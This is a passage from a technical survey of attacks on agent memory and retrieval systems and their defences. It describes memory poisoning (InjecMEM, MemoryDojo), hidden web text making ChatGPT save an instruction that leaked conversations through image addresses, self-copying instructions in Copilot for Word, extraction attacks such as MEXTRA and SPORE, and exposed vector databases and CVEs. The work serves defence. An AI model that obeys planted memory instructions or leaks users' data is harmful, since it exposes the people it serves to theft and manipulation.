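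*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that poisons an agent's memory with a single message. The first part of the message mentions many aspects of a subject, such as health, so that later questions on the subject retrieve the message. The second part is a short string of tokens, optimized to make the language model give a fixed answer no matter where in a long prompt the string appears. The attacker has the language model's parameters but can't see inside the memory system.

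In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the memory system MemoryOS, the search returned the planted record for 46.5% of later questions on the subject. When it did, the model gave the fixed answer 76.6% of the time, so the attack succeeded on 35.6% of the questions overall. On another memory system, MemGPT, it succeeded on 18.1%.

A string optimized for the 7-billion-parameter model had no effect on the 14-billion-parameter model. When Tian and colleagues optimized one string for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models together, it worked on the 14-billion-parameter model in 64% of the cases where the search returned it. A combination of three strings, each written for a different company's model, worked on all three models. The attack suits systems that save conversations word for word. A system that rewrites them before saving would probably break the string, though an attacker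 could write a harmful note in plain language instead.

### One instruction in five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, traced plain-language instructions of this kind through five memory systems. They added an instruction to one tool result that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna read during its first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or team messaging. In a second test, another language model first improved the instruction using feedback from trial runs on each memory system.

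| Memory system | What it keeps | Runs in which it saved the plain instruction | Later tasks affected, plain | Later tasks affected, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 98% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Several tiers of memory | 99% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 98% | 20% | 30% |

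These figures count a save even if only part of the instruction's meaning survived. Mem0 saved the instruction less often, possibly because it extracts facts from each session and drops the rest. Graphiti nearly always saved it, but its search returns separate facts. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned left the instruction out.

The improved instructions often took effect only later. The agent followed them immediately in 4% to 26% of runs, and in every memory system they affected a higher share of later tasks. A security test that ended with the first session would therefore have underestimated the attack. With the plain instructions, the immediate effect was stronger.

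Fuller memories again weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from all four fields and loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory beforehand, the instruction affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks. But because an agent performs many tasks, a 5% rate per task with Memora still meant that 45% of runs had at least one affected task.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Word

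The security researcher Johann Rehberger began testing ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it in 2024. According to Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, he showed that outside content could make ChatGPT remember that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted the Earth was flat.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger then planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. When ChatGPT's macOS app read a web page, hidden text on the page made it save a memory that applied to all future conversations. From then on, ChatGPT loaded an invisible image from Rehberger's server with each reply and put the conversation into the image's address, so the server received everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered.

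In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that websites could plant memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as one of model safety, not security. In June, Rehberger demonstrated that conversations could be stolen through images, and OpenAI blocked that route in September. The fix did not stop websites from planting memories.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar demonstration, in which a shared file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data before answering each new question. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* notes that companies connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, GitHub and Teams, which increases what a planted memory could expose. Tenable's *HackedGPT* covers seven ChatGPT vulnerabilities and attack techniques, and lists the theft of private information from users' memories among their dangers.

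An instruction can persist without any memory feature if the agent copies it into files. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (July 2026), by Håkon Måløy, demonstrates this with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word. In its example, an employee uses a market analysis from outside the company as source material for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses the report as a source, the same happens to the new document. Deleting the original analysis or clearing Copilot's memory would not stop the spread.

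Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. Måløy confirmed that Microsoft's first fix blocked the original wording, but a new version got through the same day. The second fix, on 14 July, was an upgrade to GPT-5.5. A day later Måløy reproduced the attack on GPT-5.6. The attack still worked on 28 July, when Måløy published the findings without the wording of the instructions.

### Companies that plant recommendations

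All of these were demonstrations by researchers, but Microsoft (2026) found companies planting memories in practice. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, each meant to plant a lasting preference in an AI assistant. The prompts were behind links and buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

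The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way to make AI assistants cite a website more often. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many changed an assistant's memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

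The message arrives as if the user had typed it, so a defence that distrusts retrieved documents may miss it. People do ask their assistants to remember things, so the request may also look ordinary.

### Extracting other users' questions

A shared memory can also leak what other people asked. A doctor's question about a treatment may name a patient and a diagnosis. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack on the same health-records and shopping agents that Dong and colleagues used. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and had 200 saved questions.

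A simple request to repeat the context often fails with such agents because their prompts contain long descriptions of tools and databases, and a shopping agent can only search and click. MEXTRA's prompts therefore ask for the earlier questions the agent received as examples, and tell it to output them through one of its normal actions, such as typing them into the shop's search box. Thirty prompts extracted 50 of the 200 questions from the health-records agent and 26 of 200 from the shopping agent. Without the instruction on how to output the questions, the shopping agent revealed only six.

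The main obstacle was that prompts often retrieved the same records. The health-records agent retrieves four records per prompt, so 30 prompts could have reached 120 different records, but they reached only 55. That agent compares questions by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one into another. When the researchers switched it to an embedding search, the attack extracted 20 to 27 questions instead of 50, probably because the prompts differed in wording but had much the same meaning.

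Giving each user a separate memory stops one user from extracting another's questions this way. But *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outside tool can still extract them. Many agents automatically search memory for anything related to what they have just read, including a tool's reply, and may include what they find in their next request to the tool. For example, the developer of a malicious weather service can use its replies to search the memory of anyone who asks about the weather.

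As in the attacks on document stores, repeating a command in every reply keeps bringing back the same records. Gao and colleagues' attack, SPORE, so sends the command once, leaves it in the conversation, and uses later replies only for words on new subjects. Agent software typically stops after five to 20 tool calls per question, so SPORE also saves an instruction that restarts the extraction in a later conversation. In simulations with GPT-5-mini, it extracted 80% of the records when the user could call the tool any number of times, and 47% when the user called it 20 times.

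### Separate memories and expiry

Separation also blocks the basic form of MINJA, because attackers can then poison only their own memory. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over someone else's account, but that is much harder than asking 15 questions. Separation does not help when the victim's own agent reads the harmful text, as in Rehberger's demonstration and the links Microsoft found. The setup guide would also reach Alice's memory, even in a system that separated every customer perfectly.

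Expiry limits how long a bad note can do harm. In Kathole's demonstration, agent memory lasts 30 days, long enough for the false preference to affect the invoice question. A seven-day limit would have removed it in time, but would also have deleted Alice's real preferences. Even a short limit fails if each save copies the old preferences into a new record with a new date, because the false preference would then last as long as the customer kept writing every week.

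Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where the search returned planted content, at least one result was a copy made after the original save. With the improved instructions, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original note would have left those copies in place. Expiring old records also gives little protection against an attacker who can write at any time, such as a MINJA attacker, who can plant records shortly before the victim's question.

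### Review before saving

A program can check each message before it saves anything. Dong and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o screen MINJA's questions, once with an instruction to look for claims that one patient's data is under another's number, and once with a general instruction to flag anything risky:

| Agent | Attack questions flagged, specific instruction | Attack questions flagged, general instruction | Ordinary questions flagged, general instruction |
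|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Health records, medications | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Online shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific instruction worked only when the defender already knew the form of the attack. The general instruction caught fewer than half of the attacks on shopping and exam questions and would have blocked two thirds of the ordinary questions about patients.

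User approval can fail too. The shopping agent saved only tasks with a satisfactory result, but when users share a memory, the attacker is the one judging the result of the attacker's own task. Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign the records of tasks it completes, which would expose records written by someone else. MINJA's records would pass this check because the agent wrote them.

The person a note describes is a better reviewer. Alice would know that she never asked for a link in every reply. She would soon get annoyed if she had to approve a note after every turn, but the program could ask only when a note changes a preference. Rehberger and Microsoft advise people to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. That is practical for a short list of facts, but less so for an agent with thousands of saved tasks.

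### Notes as facts, never as instructions

A program can also tell the model to treat notes only as information, not as instructions. That might stop a note that orders the agent to send every conversation to a server, but none of these experiments tested the rule. An attacker can often get the same result by phrasing the note as a fact, such as "This customer prefers replies with a login link" or a claim that patient A's data is under B's number. The rule would also block instructions that people save intentionally, such as a request for formal replies.

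It is safer to limit which decisions an agent may base on its notes. The support agent can use a note to decide how to greet Alice, but it should always take the login address from the current help article. Similarly, the program around a health-records agent can compare the patient number in the doctor's question with the number in the database lookup. If they differ, the program can stop the lookup, whatever the agent's memory contains.

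## Unprotected database and feature servers, from 2024

Some real stores let anyone on the internet read or change their contents. Attacking them doesn't require writing text that a search will return and a model will treat as true, as planting passages does.

In August 2024, Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* described a search for unprotected vector databases. The company's researchers used tools that find devices reachable from the internet, then checked whether each database required a login and whether they could extract its data. About 30 servers held what appeared to be corporate or private data, including financial records, job applicants' resumes and customers' personal details. One belonged to an engineering company and contained private emails. The researchers needed no special tools to extract the data, because most of these products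 have a web page or programming interface for exporting it.

Visitors could use the same interfaces to change or delete data. The databases open to poisoning included one with patient information that a medical chatbot used, and others with product documentation and a company's questions and answers. Legit Security does not say how many servers it checked, so no rate can be calculated from the 30.

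Direct access also lets an attacker poison a vector database without crafting any text. The database stores each text beside its embedding, and someone with write access can change one without the other. In the two-number example, document A at (0.8, 0.6) scored 0.8 for the query about logging in. If an attacker changes its vector to (0, 1), the score falls to 0 and A drops out of the results, although its text is unchanged. A false article stored with the vector (1, 0) would come first, however it was worded. Legit Security warns that edits to vectors alone are extremely hard to identify. The owner could find them by re-embedding every text and comparing the results with the stored vectors.

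The researchers also scanned 959 servers running Flowise, a tool for building language-model applications with little programming. Most required a password, but 438 had a known flaw that let visitors bypass it. The team found a couple of dozen secrets on these servers, including database passwords and keys for Pinecone's vector database. Anyone who finds such a key in another program can get into a database that is otherwise well protected. Most of the companies that Legit Security contacted blocked access.

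### A third of the reachable Chroma servers

UpGuard (2025), another security company, surveyed only the open-source vector database Chroma (also called ChromaDB). In April 2025 it found 1,170 Chroma servers reachable from the internet. It asked each server for a list of its collections, which are groups of documents, and then requested the data in each collection. It received data from 406 servers, or 35%. The rest returned a login error or were empty, so probably more than 406 servers had no login.

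Most of the 406 servers seemed to be experiments with little data of their own. About a third had five or more collections, and one had 4,315. Several held descriptions of rental properties in India, which a chatbot would give to any visitor. Others held more sensitive data. A service for online shops had loaded its customer support chats onto one server, and another exposed personal information about Canva Creators, who make content for the design company Canva.

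Chroma requires no login unless the owner turns one on. UpGuard points out that Elasticsearch, an older search database, once had the same default, and that its developers changed it because of frequent leaks. In a separate study of Flowise, UpGuard found that every instance managed by the Flowise company had a login, while developers who ran their own copies often ran them without one.

Both companies sell security products, but their method was simple and others could repeat it. They found servers that an attacker could have used, but neither reported signs of an attack. UpGuard demonstrated poisoning by replacing documents in a Chroma database set up for the demonstration.

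### Secrets and code released before the check

A login protects a server only if the server checks it before acting on a request. Several flaws published in 2026 let servers act on requests without checking the login first. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

The simplest flaw was in AnythingLLM, an application that lets users chat with their documents. According to *CVE-2026-24477 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, a setup page could reveal the key to the application's Qdrant vector database without requiring a login. The key gave full read and write access. Qdrant itself worked correctly, since the leaked key was valid. The flaw's severity score of 8.7 out of 10 accounts for the loss of confidentiality but not for damage to the data, so it understates the risk of poisoning.

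A flaw in ChromaDB's Python server let people run code on it without a valid login, as Tonglet, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, explains in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (2026). A program that creates a collection can name the embedding model for it, and the server downloads that model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Some models include code that can run as the model loads. The server loaded the model before checking the login. It then rejected the request, so the owner saw only a failed call, but the code had already run with access to the server's keys and all its stored data.

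Tonglet found that 73% of the ChromaDB servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw. The share at risk was probably lower, because the flaw does not affect ChromaDB's Rust server, which the project's Docker images have used since version 1.0.0. HiddenLayer first reported the flaw to the developers in February 2026, tried to reach them three more times, and published it in May without a reply.

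Checking the login first would not have been enough. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes the same unsafe loading in a second function, which does check the login first. Any user with permission to update a collection could still make the server run a stranger's code.

Feast's flaws involve serialization, which turns an object in a running program into bytes that another program can later use to rebuild it. Feast serializes the functions that compute features in order to store them. The Python format it uses can include instructions that run when the object is rebuilt, so a server that rebuilds an object from an untrusted person can run that person's code.

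The first of three such flaws was in the job that copies features into the online store. The job could build arbitrary objects from two configuration files before validating them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-11157* (2026). This flaw is the least serious of the three because an attacker first had to be able to edit those files.

The second was in the registry server, which accepts new feature definitions over a network. It rebuilt the function in a definition, running its code, before checking whether the sender had permission to submit it, so turning on authorization did not help. Red Hat, a software company that includes Feast in its OpenShift AI product, tried the attack on version 0.62.0. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56121*, the attack worked only when someone had explicitly started a registry server, which a default installation does not do.

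The third also affects the feature server, because the server loads functions from the registry and rebuilds them. Red Hat's *Unsafe dill deserialization of registry-stored UDFs* (2026) notes that one feature server can serve several teams, so a function stored by one team could reach another team's data.

| Flaw | What the server did too early | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnythingLLM, CVE-2026-24477 | Released the database key | Before 1.10.0 | 1.10.0 |
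| ChromaDB, CVE-2026-45829 | Loaded a model named by the client | Python server, 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | None by mid-June 2026 |
| Feast, CVE-2025-11157 | Built objects from configuration files | Before 0.54.0 | 0.54.0 |
| Feast, CVE-2026-56121 | Rebuilt a function sent to the registry server | Before 0.63.0 | 0.63.0 |
| Feast, CVE-2026-18948 | Rebuilt functions on the registry and feature servers | Feast in Red Hat OpenShift AI | Updated feature servers for versions 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 |

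GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) lists the range of affected ChromaDB versions and no fix. MITRE's *unsafe dill deserialization of registry-stored udfs* (2026), the official CVE record for the last flaw, still listed other parts of OpenShift AI as affected on 19 November, including several notebook environments for data scientists.

ChromaDB and Feast both read a request before checking whether the user had permission to make it. A server needs to know what a request is about to check permission, and reading it first is harmless if it contains only plain data. In these products, however, reading the request could mean loading a model or rebuilding a function, either of which could run code before the check. A safer design reads only the user's identity and the name of the collection or feature, checks the permission, and then processes the rest.

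Official records show no confirmed attacks using these flaws, but they are weak evidence that none occurred. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the third Feast flaw on 11 August 2026, one day after the flaw was published. For AnythingLLM, MITRE's *AnythingLLM has key leak in `systemSettings.js`* (2026) includes a CISA note from April that a demonstration of the attack existed. The ChromaDB flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited flaws in May, according to CraftedSignal's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability CVE-2026-45829 Allows Remote Code Execution* (2026). According to vuln.today's *Feast*, the registry server flaw was not on the list either, although attack code for it was public.

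### What control of the registry allows

Someone who can change a definition in the feature registry can make Feast compute false values without changing any stored values.

The bank's fraud model blocks a card with eight payment attempts in an hour and no recent purchases. A thief with write access to the registry could change the definition of the purchase count so that it adds four for certain cards. Eight attempts with no purchases would then score 0.14 instead of 0.55. The change takes effect when the server reloads the registry if Feast computes the count on request, or at the next run if a scheduled job computes it. Any training data computed later from the same definition will also contain the false count, so a comparison of live and training values would show no difference.

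The unsafe rebuilding also gives the attacker this control over features whose definitions they never changed. A stored function runs under the feature server's account, so a function attached to one feature can read or overwrite any other data that account can reach. In its bug report on the third flaw, Red Hat recommends that Feast's documentation describe permission to write to the registry as equivalent to permission to run code on the feature server.

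Some of this is by design, since feature definitions are Python programs. In another bug report, Red Hat describes a scheduled job that runs every Python file in a team's repository under the same account as the feature server. A team that can edit only its own definitions can therefore obtain that server's credentials. Giving the job a separate account with fewer permissions would prevent this.

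### Ordinary security first

These cases support the view that companies should secure their servers before they worry about crafted text. An attacker with direct write access doesn't have to guess what users will ask or know the embedding model. They can also delete the genuine articles, so a single false text has nothing to compete with.

Requiring a login would have protected the databases that Legit Security and UpGuard read. Feast, like Chroma, requires no login by default, according to Red Hat's *Default authentication mode is no_auth* (2026). But a login would not have prevented attacks through the flaws in ChromaDB and Feast's registry server, and most of the 438 vulnerable Flowise servers probably required one. In September 2026, vuln.today reported that Feast versions up to 0.66.0 accepted forged login tokens because they did not verify the tokens' signatures. That flaw affects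 only servers whose owners had turned on both logins and permissions.

A private network would have protected servers from outsiders in many of these cases. Tonglet recommends one for ChromaDB's Python server, and Red Hat recommends one for Feast. It would also have made AnythingLLM's leaked key useless to an outsider who could reach the application but not its database. It would have helped with two more Feast flaws, which let callers without a login read files on the feature server (GCVE's *CVE-2026-23536*, 2026) and write files there (Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23537*).

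Isolation protects much less against an attacker who is already inside the network. Companies often run Feast on a cluster, a group of machines that together run many programs. With Feast's default settings, any program in the cluster can read and write every team's features unless the administrator adds network rules. An attacker who takes over a minor internal tool could then read or change the features used for fraud detection. Stricter rules could limit access to the few programs that need the feature server, but one of those might be a chatbot open to the public.

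Updating the software would have fixed AnythingLLM and the first two Feast flaws, but ChromaDB's users had no corrected version to install in the weeks after its flaw was published. Updates may also leave an unsafe setting unchanged, so an owner who installs every new version can still have a server without a login.

Separate credentials limit the damage when one leaks. If AnythingLLM had used one key for searching and another for adding documents, and the page had revealed only the first, a visitor could have read the database but not poisoned it. But the server has to enforce these limits. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) reports that ChromaDB's built-in permission system checked whether a user could read or write, but not whose data the permission covered. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes a related fault in the Rust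 server, which let any logged-in user who had a collection's identifier read or change the collection, even if it belonged to another customer. For highly sensitive data, a separate server for each customer is safer than separate accounts on a shared one, though it costs more to run.

Whether open servers cause more harm than crafted text is unknown. The surveys counted real servers, while most research on crafted text comes from laboratory tests. But Microsoft found companies trying to poison assistants' memories, and the records of these server flaws contain no confirmed attacks. The main reason to start with ordinary security is that turning on a login or closing a port is usually quick and stops attackers who know nothing about language models.

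None of these measures would have stopped Weckert's phones, the questions that poison a shared memory or the harmless-looking queries that copy a document store. In each case, the server receives a valid request from someone it is meant to serve. An employee who can edit the company wiki can submit a false article about single sign-on through the same account, network and software as a true one, and the database will accept it.

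## Permissions enforced during retrieval, from 2024

An employee with a valid account should not be able to read every document that the company's chatbot can search. Pinecone's *RAG with Access Control* distinguishes authentication, which verifies who a user is, from authorization, which decides what that user may read or change. A server login handles only authentication. Authorization is harder in retrieval because the documents come from systems with their own permissions, and copying a document does not automatically copy its permissions.

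### How copying removes permissions

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that searches its wiki, shared folders and personnel files. The indexing program uses an account that can read everything, since it would otherwise miss documents. It copies the text of each document into the index but not the access rules, such as one that lets only two managers open a certain salary letter. When another employee asks what a colleague earns, the chatbot searches the index under its own account and finds the letter.

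To prevent this, the indexing program has to copy the permissions too, and the search has to apply them to the person asking. Özgür and Uygun (2024) proposed an early design of this kind in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*. Each document has a list of permitted roles and a NATO classification level, each user has roles and a clearance level, and the search covers only documents the user may read. They report no experiments. Permissions are easier to apply to retrieval than to training, because nobody can filter a trained model's parameters for each reader. Özgür and Uygun therefore suggest training a separate expert model for every combination of role and level. Four roles and five levels would require 20 experts, whereas a single labelled index could serve everyone.

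If the search never returns the salary letter, no wording of the question can make the model repeat it. A company could instead retrieve everything and tell the model which documents the user must not see, but the letter would then be in the prompt, protected only by the model following that instruction. In the extraction tests described earlier, telling Llama 3 not to repeat its context made almost no difference. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that models understand complex permission structures poorly and that prompt injection can override the rules.

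### Roles, attributes and groups of features

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as nurse or accountant, and then assigns roles to people. A person may read any document that at least one of their roles may read:

readable(u) = the union of documents(r) over every role r that user u holds

According to *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026), companies often have tens of thousands of users but only tens to hundreds of roles. Granting access by role therefore leaves administrators with far fewer rules to maintain than listing every document's readers by name.

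Attribute-based access control makes the decision from facts about the reader, the document and sometimes the situation, such as the time of day. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, uses a rule with two attributes:

allowed(u, v) = (tenant of v = tenant of u) and (sensitivity of v ≤ clearance of u)

Here v is a stored item, and a tenant is one of several organizations or departments that share a system. If Acme is a tenant, an Acme engineer with "internal" clearance can read Acme's public and internal documents, but not its confidential ones or anything belonging to another tenant. With 50 tenants and four levels, defining a role for every combination would take 200 roles, while the attribute rule would stay the same.

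Feast applies roles to groups of features. An administrator can let a marketing program read the group that contains customers' plan tiers but not the group that holds the support agent's memory. To hide a single feature, such as total spend, the administrator has to put it in a group of its own. ScyllaDB, a database with vector search, also controls access only by whole table, checking whether a user may read the table before the query reaches its vector index.

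Permission to read a table does not limit which rows a program reads, so the support agent could still look up customer C1002 while answering Alice. The program around the model can prevent this by taking the customer number from Alice's login.

### Filtering the results

Xu and colleagues observe that access controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. The size of the reduction depends on when the system applies the permissions.

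Post-filtering searches the whole index and then removes results that the reader may not see, before the program builds the prompt. Suppose the index holds a million chunks, an employee may read 1% of them, and permission is unrelated to similarity. A top-10 search then leaves

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 readable results on average

and about 90% of searches leave none, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. To keep ten results on average, the system has to fetch 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 chunks. Even then, almost half of all searches leave fewer than ten, because the number varies around the average. Fetching about 1,570 chunks would leave at least ten in 95% of searches.

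Whether a user is allowed to read a document is often related to how similar the document is to their query. An accountant who asks about invoices will mostly match accounting documents that they are allowed to read. If the accountant asks about a planned reorganization, the closest thousand chunks may all be in the directors' files, and post-filtering would remove them all.

Fetching more chunks also means searching the index more thoroughly. Many vector indices are graphs in which each vector has links to other vectors close to it. A search enters the graph at one vector, keeps moving to neighbours closer to the query, and maintains a list of the best candidates so far. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, give the usual length of this list as five to ten times the number of results requested. With post-filtering,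 they multiply that length by

λ = (vectors in the index) / (vectors in the index that the reader may read)

For the employee who may read 1% of the index, λ is 100, so a list of 50 to 100 candidates grows to 5,000 to 10,000, and search time grows roughly in proportion. For a director who may read 90%, λ is only about 1.1, so post-filtering is a sensible choice.

### Filtering during the search

Pre-filtering applies permissions before or during the search. The simplest version compares the query with every chunk the employee may read. If the employee may read 10,000 of a million chunks, this takes only 10,000 comparisons, and it cannot miss a close match among them. It is also the fastest method for small collections. In tests by Han and colleagues, scanning every vector was faster than a graph search for up to about 3,000 vectors.

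For larger collections, the search can move through the graph and skip vectors the employee can't read, but it may then run out of links to follow. If each vector has 16 neighbours and the employee can read 1% of them, each vector has only 0.16 readable neighbours on average, so most searches would get stuck.

ACORN, a method from 2024, gives each vector a longer list of neighbours so that enough remain after filtering. If a role can read only 1% of the data, each vector would need about 1,600 neighbours to keep 16 readable ones. The lists must be long enough for the role that can read the least data. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, that role would have required lists 23,810 times the normal length, so they capped the factor at 12 and scanned the readable vectors directly for any role that could read less than a twelfth of the data.

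Filtered-DiskANN, from 2023, uses the labels when it builds the graph, adding links that keep a search close to vectors with the right label. Both methods handle a permission like any other search condition, such as a product's colour or price. Han and colleagues argue that this misses an opportunity, because a company's roles are few, change slowly and overlap heavily.

### Separate indices and selective copies

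If each role has its own index, a search never touches vectors that the role may not read. But a handbook that 40 roles may read is stored 40 times. In tests by Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, one index per role took 3.5 to 7 times as much memory as a single shared index. One index for each combination of roles took up to 408 times as much and was only slightly faster.

The HoneyBee system copies documents only where the copies save enough time. It starts with all roles in one partition, which has its own index. It then moves roles one at a time from the largest partition to a new one, choosing the role whose move should save the most time relative to the extra memory it uses. When a person searches, the system looks up which partitions cover their roles, searches those, removes results the person isn't allowed to read and merges the rest.

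The tests used invented permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. The table compares HoneyBee with post-filtering on one shared index:

| Permissions | Results requested | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hierarchy, one role per person | 10 | 1.4 times | 6 times as fast |
| Company hierarchy, one role per person | 100 | 1.24 times | 13.5 times as fast |
| Groups of job functions, up to three roles per person | 10 | About 3 times | More than twice as fast |
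| Random | 10 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times as fast |

A few partitions serve a hierarchy well because people in the same department can read much the same documents, a pattern HoneyBee can't use when permissions are random. When each person held up to nine roles, they could read so much of the data that post-filtering was about as fast as one index per role, while using about a seventh of the memory. HoneyBee also works with other index types. Using ACORN within each partition made searches about 3.5 times as fast as using a single ACORN index, but took 1.2 times the memory.

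The access-aware index that Han and colleagues published in May 2026, called VEDA, divides the data more finely. It first sorts vectors into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them. With two roles, nurse and accountant, there are three blocks: documents for nurses only, for accountants only, and for both. The program can then do two things with a block:

- It can copy the shared block into the nurses' index. This takes storage, but everything in that index remains readable to nurses.
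- It can merge the shared block with the accountants' block. This takes no extra storage, but a nurse's search then has to pass over accounting documents.

Until it reaches a storage limit, VEDA makes the copies and merges that save the most time. At query time, it first searches the indices in which the reader may see everything. It then briefly searches each mixed index and continues only if that could improve its results. In one set of tests, it could skip the longer search on at least 68% of visits to mixed indices.

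On three datasets, VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee and 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, which chooses its indices based on past queries. These are the inventors' own tests, and the main comparison allowed only 10% extra storage. That limit may have left HoneyBee little room to make useful copies, because it keeps all of a role's documents in one partition. VEDA took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes to plan the layout for a million vectors. A simplified version, EffVEDA, took two to four seconds and searched almost as fast.

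A fast search can still miss documents that the reader is allowed to see. Han and colleagues measured this with recall, the share of the ten closest readable vectors that a search finds. The table shows results on a million image vectors, for queries taken from outside the data that the reader may see:

| Design | Storage | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One index per role | 11.4 times | At least 99% |
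| VEDA | 1.1 times | At least 99% |
| ACORN with longer neighbour lists | 1.1 times | 94–97% |
| HoneyBee | 1.1 times | 90–93% |
| One shared index with post-filtering | 1 time | 90–93% |
| ACORN-1, a lighter version of ACORN | 1.1 times | Below 40% |

Low recall can do harm even though it leaks nothing. Han and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose search misses a record the doctor was allowed to read, which could change a treatment decision.

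### What hidden documents can reveal

A filter can remove every forbidden document and still reveal that some exist. Suppose a post-filtering system fetches exactly ten chunks, and an employee's question about redundancies in the Leeds office returns nothing. At least ten hidden chunks then match the question better than anything the employee may read, unless the service also drops weak matches or the search missed something. The employee might work out who is under discussion by repeating the question with different colleagues' names.

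The system could keep fetching until it has ten results the user is allowed to read. Users then can't infer hidden matches from the number of results, but the search takes longer when many hidden documents match. This delay is small compared with the seconds a language model may take to write an answer, so it matters more where people can query the search service directly.

Keyword scores can also leak information about documents a user cannot open. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, which it identifies by counting how many documents contain each word. If that count includes restricted documents, a user who sees exact scores may be able to tell whether a project's code name appears in them.

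Shared caches can leak the text itself. Some chatbots save an answer and reuse it when someone asks a similar question, which is faster and cheaper than calling the model again. If answers are stored by question alone, a manager's answer about salaries could go to the next employee who asks. The program can prevent this by also storing each answer under the asker's permissions, but it will then find fewer answers to reuse. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's documents, and demonstrated a leak of secret data through the caching used in retrieval.

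Keeping a separate index for each role prevents counts, search times and keyword scores from giving clues about hidden documents, because the index contains only documents the role can read. HoneyBee and VEDA save storage by allowing an index to include some vectors that a user isn't permitted to read, so they probably still leak some of these clues. Their published tests measured speed, storage and accuracy. How much an attacker could learn from such clues in practice remains an open question.

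### Outdated permissions and summaries

Permissions change after the indexing program has copied them. If it copies them once a night, an employee who leaves the finance team in the morning can search finance documents for the rest of the day. Looking up the employee's roles at each query prevents this, but it does not help if someone marks a wiki page confidential, because the page's chunks still have the old label.

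Access-aware indices handle some changes more easily than others. In HoneyBee, giving a person a different role only changes a small table listing which partitions to search, but moving documents between roles means updating the partitions. Han and colleagues warn that removing a role's vectors from a single shared graph can break its connections and force a complete rebuild. VEDA's layout can absorb such changes locally, but Han and colleagues list continuous updates and withdrawn permissions as open problems.

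Checking permissions again after retrieval reduces the risk. Pinecone describes applying permissions both before and after retrieval, using SpiceDB, an open-source permission service. The copied labels can narrow the search, and the program can then use SpiceDB to check whether the person may still read each of the ten results. These ten lookups take little time and catch permissions withdrawn since the labels were last copied. Documents the person has gained access to since then will still be missing, because the outdated labels exclude them from the search, but this is an inconvenience rather than a leak.

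Neither check helps once information has moved into a new text. Many systems summarize groups of documents in advance, and agents save notes on what they have read. A summary can contain facts from any of its sources, so a safe rule admits only people who may read all of them:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n)

The symbol ∩ means that a person must be in every group. For example, a summary might draw on three documents: an engineering plan open to all staff, a budget open to finance and the directors, and a personnel report open to human resources and the directors. Only the directors may read the summary. If the program gave the summary the engineering plan's permissions, all staff could read about the budget.

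The rule is so strict that a summary of 200 documents from across a company might have no permitted readers, even if it contained nothing sensitive. Someone with access to all the sources could review the summary and approve it for a wider group. The company could also write a separate summary for each group of readers, though this would cost more.

### Checks at every step through a graph

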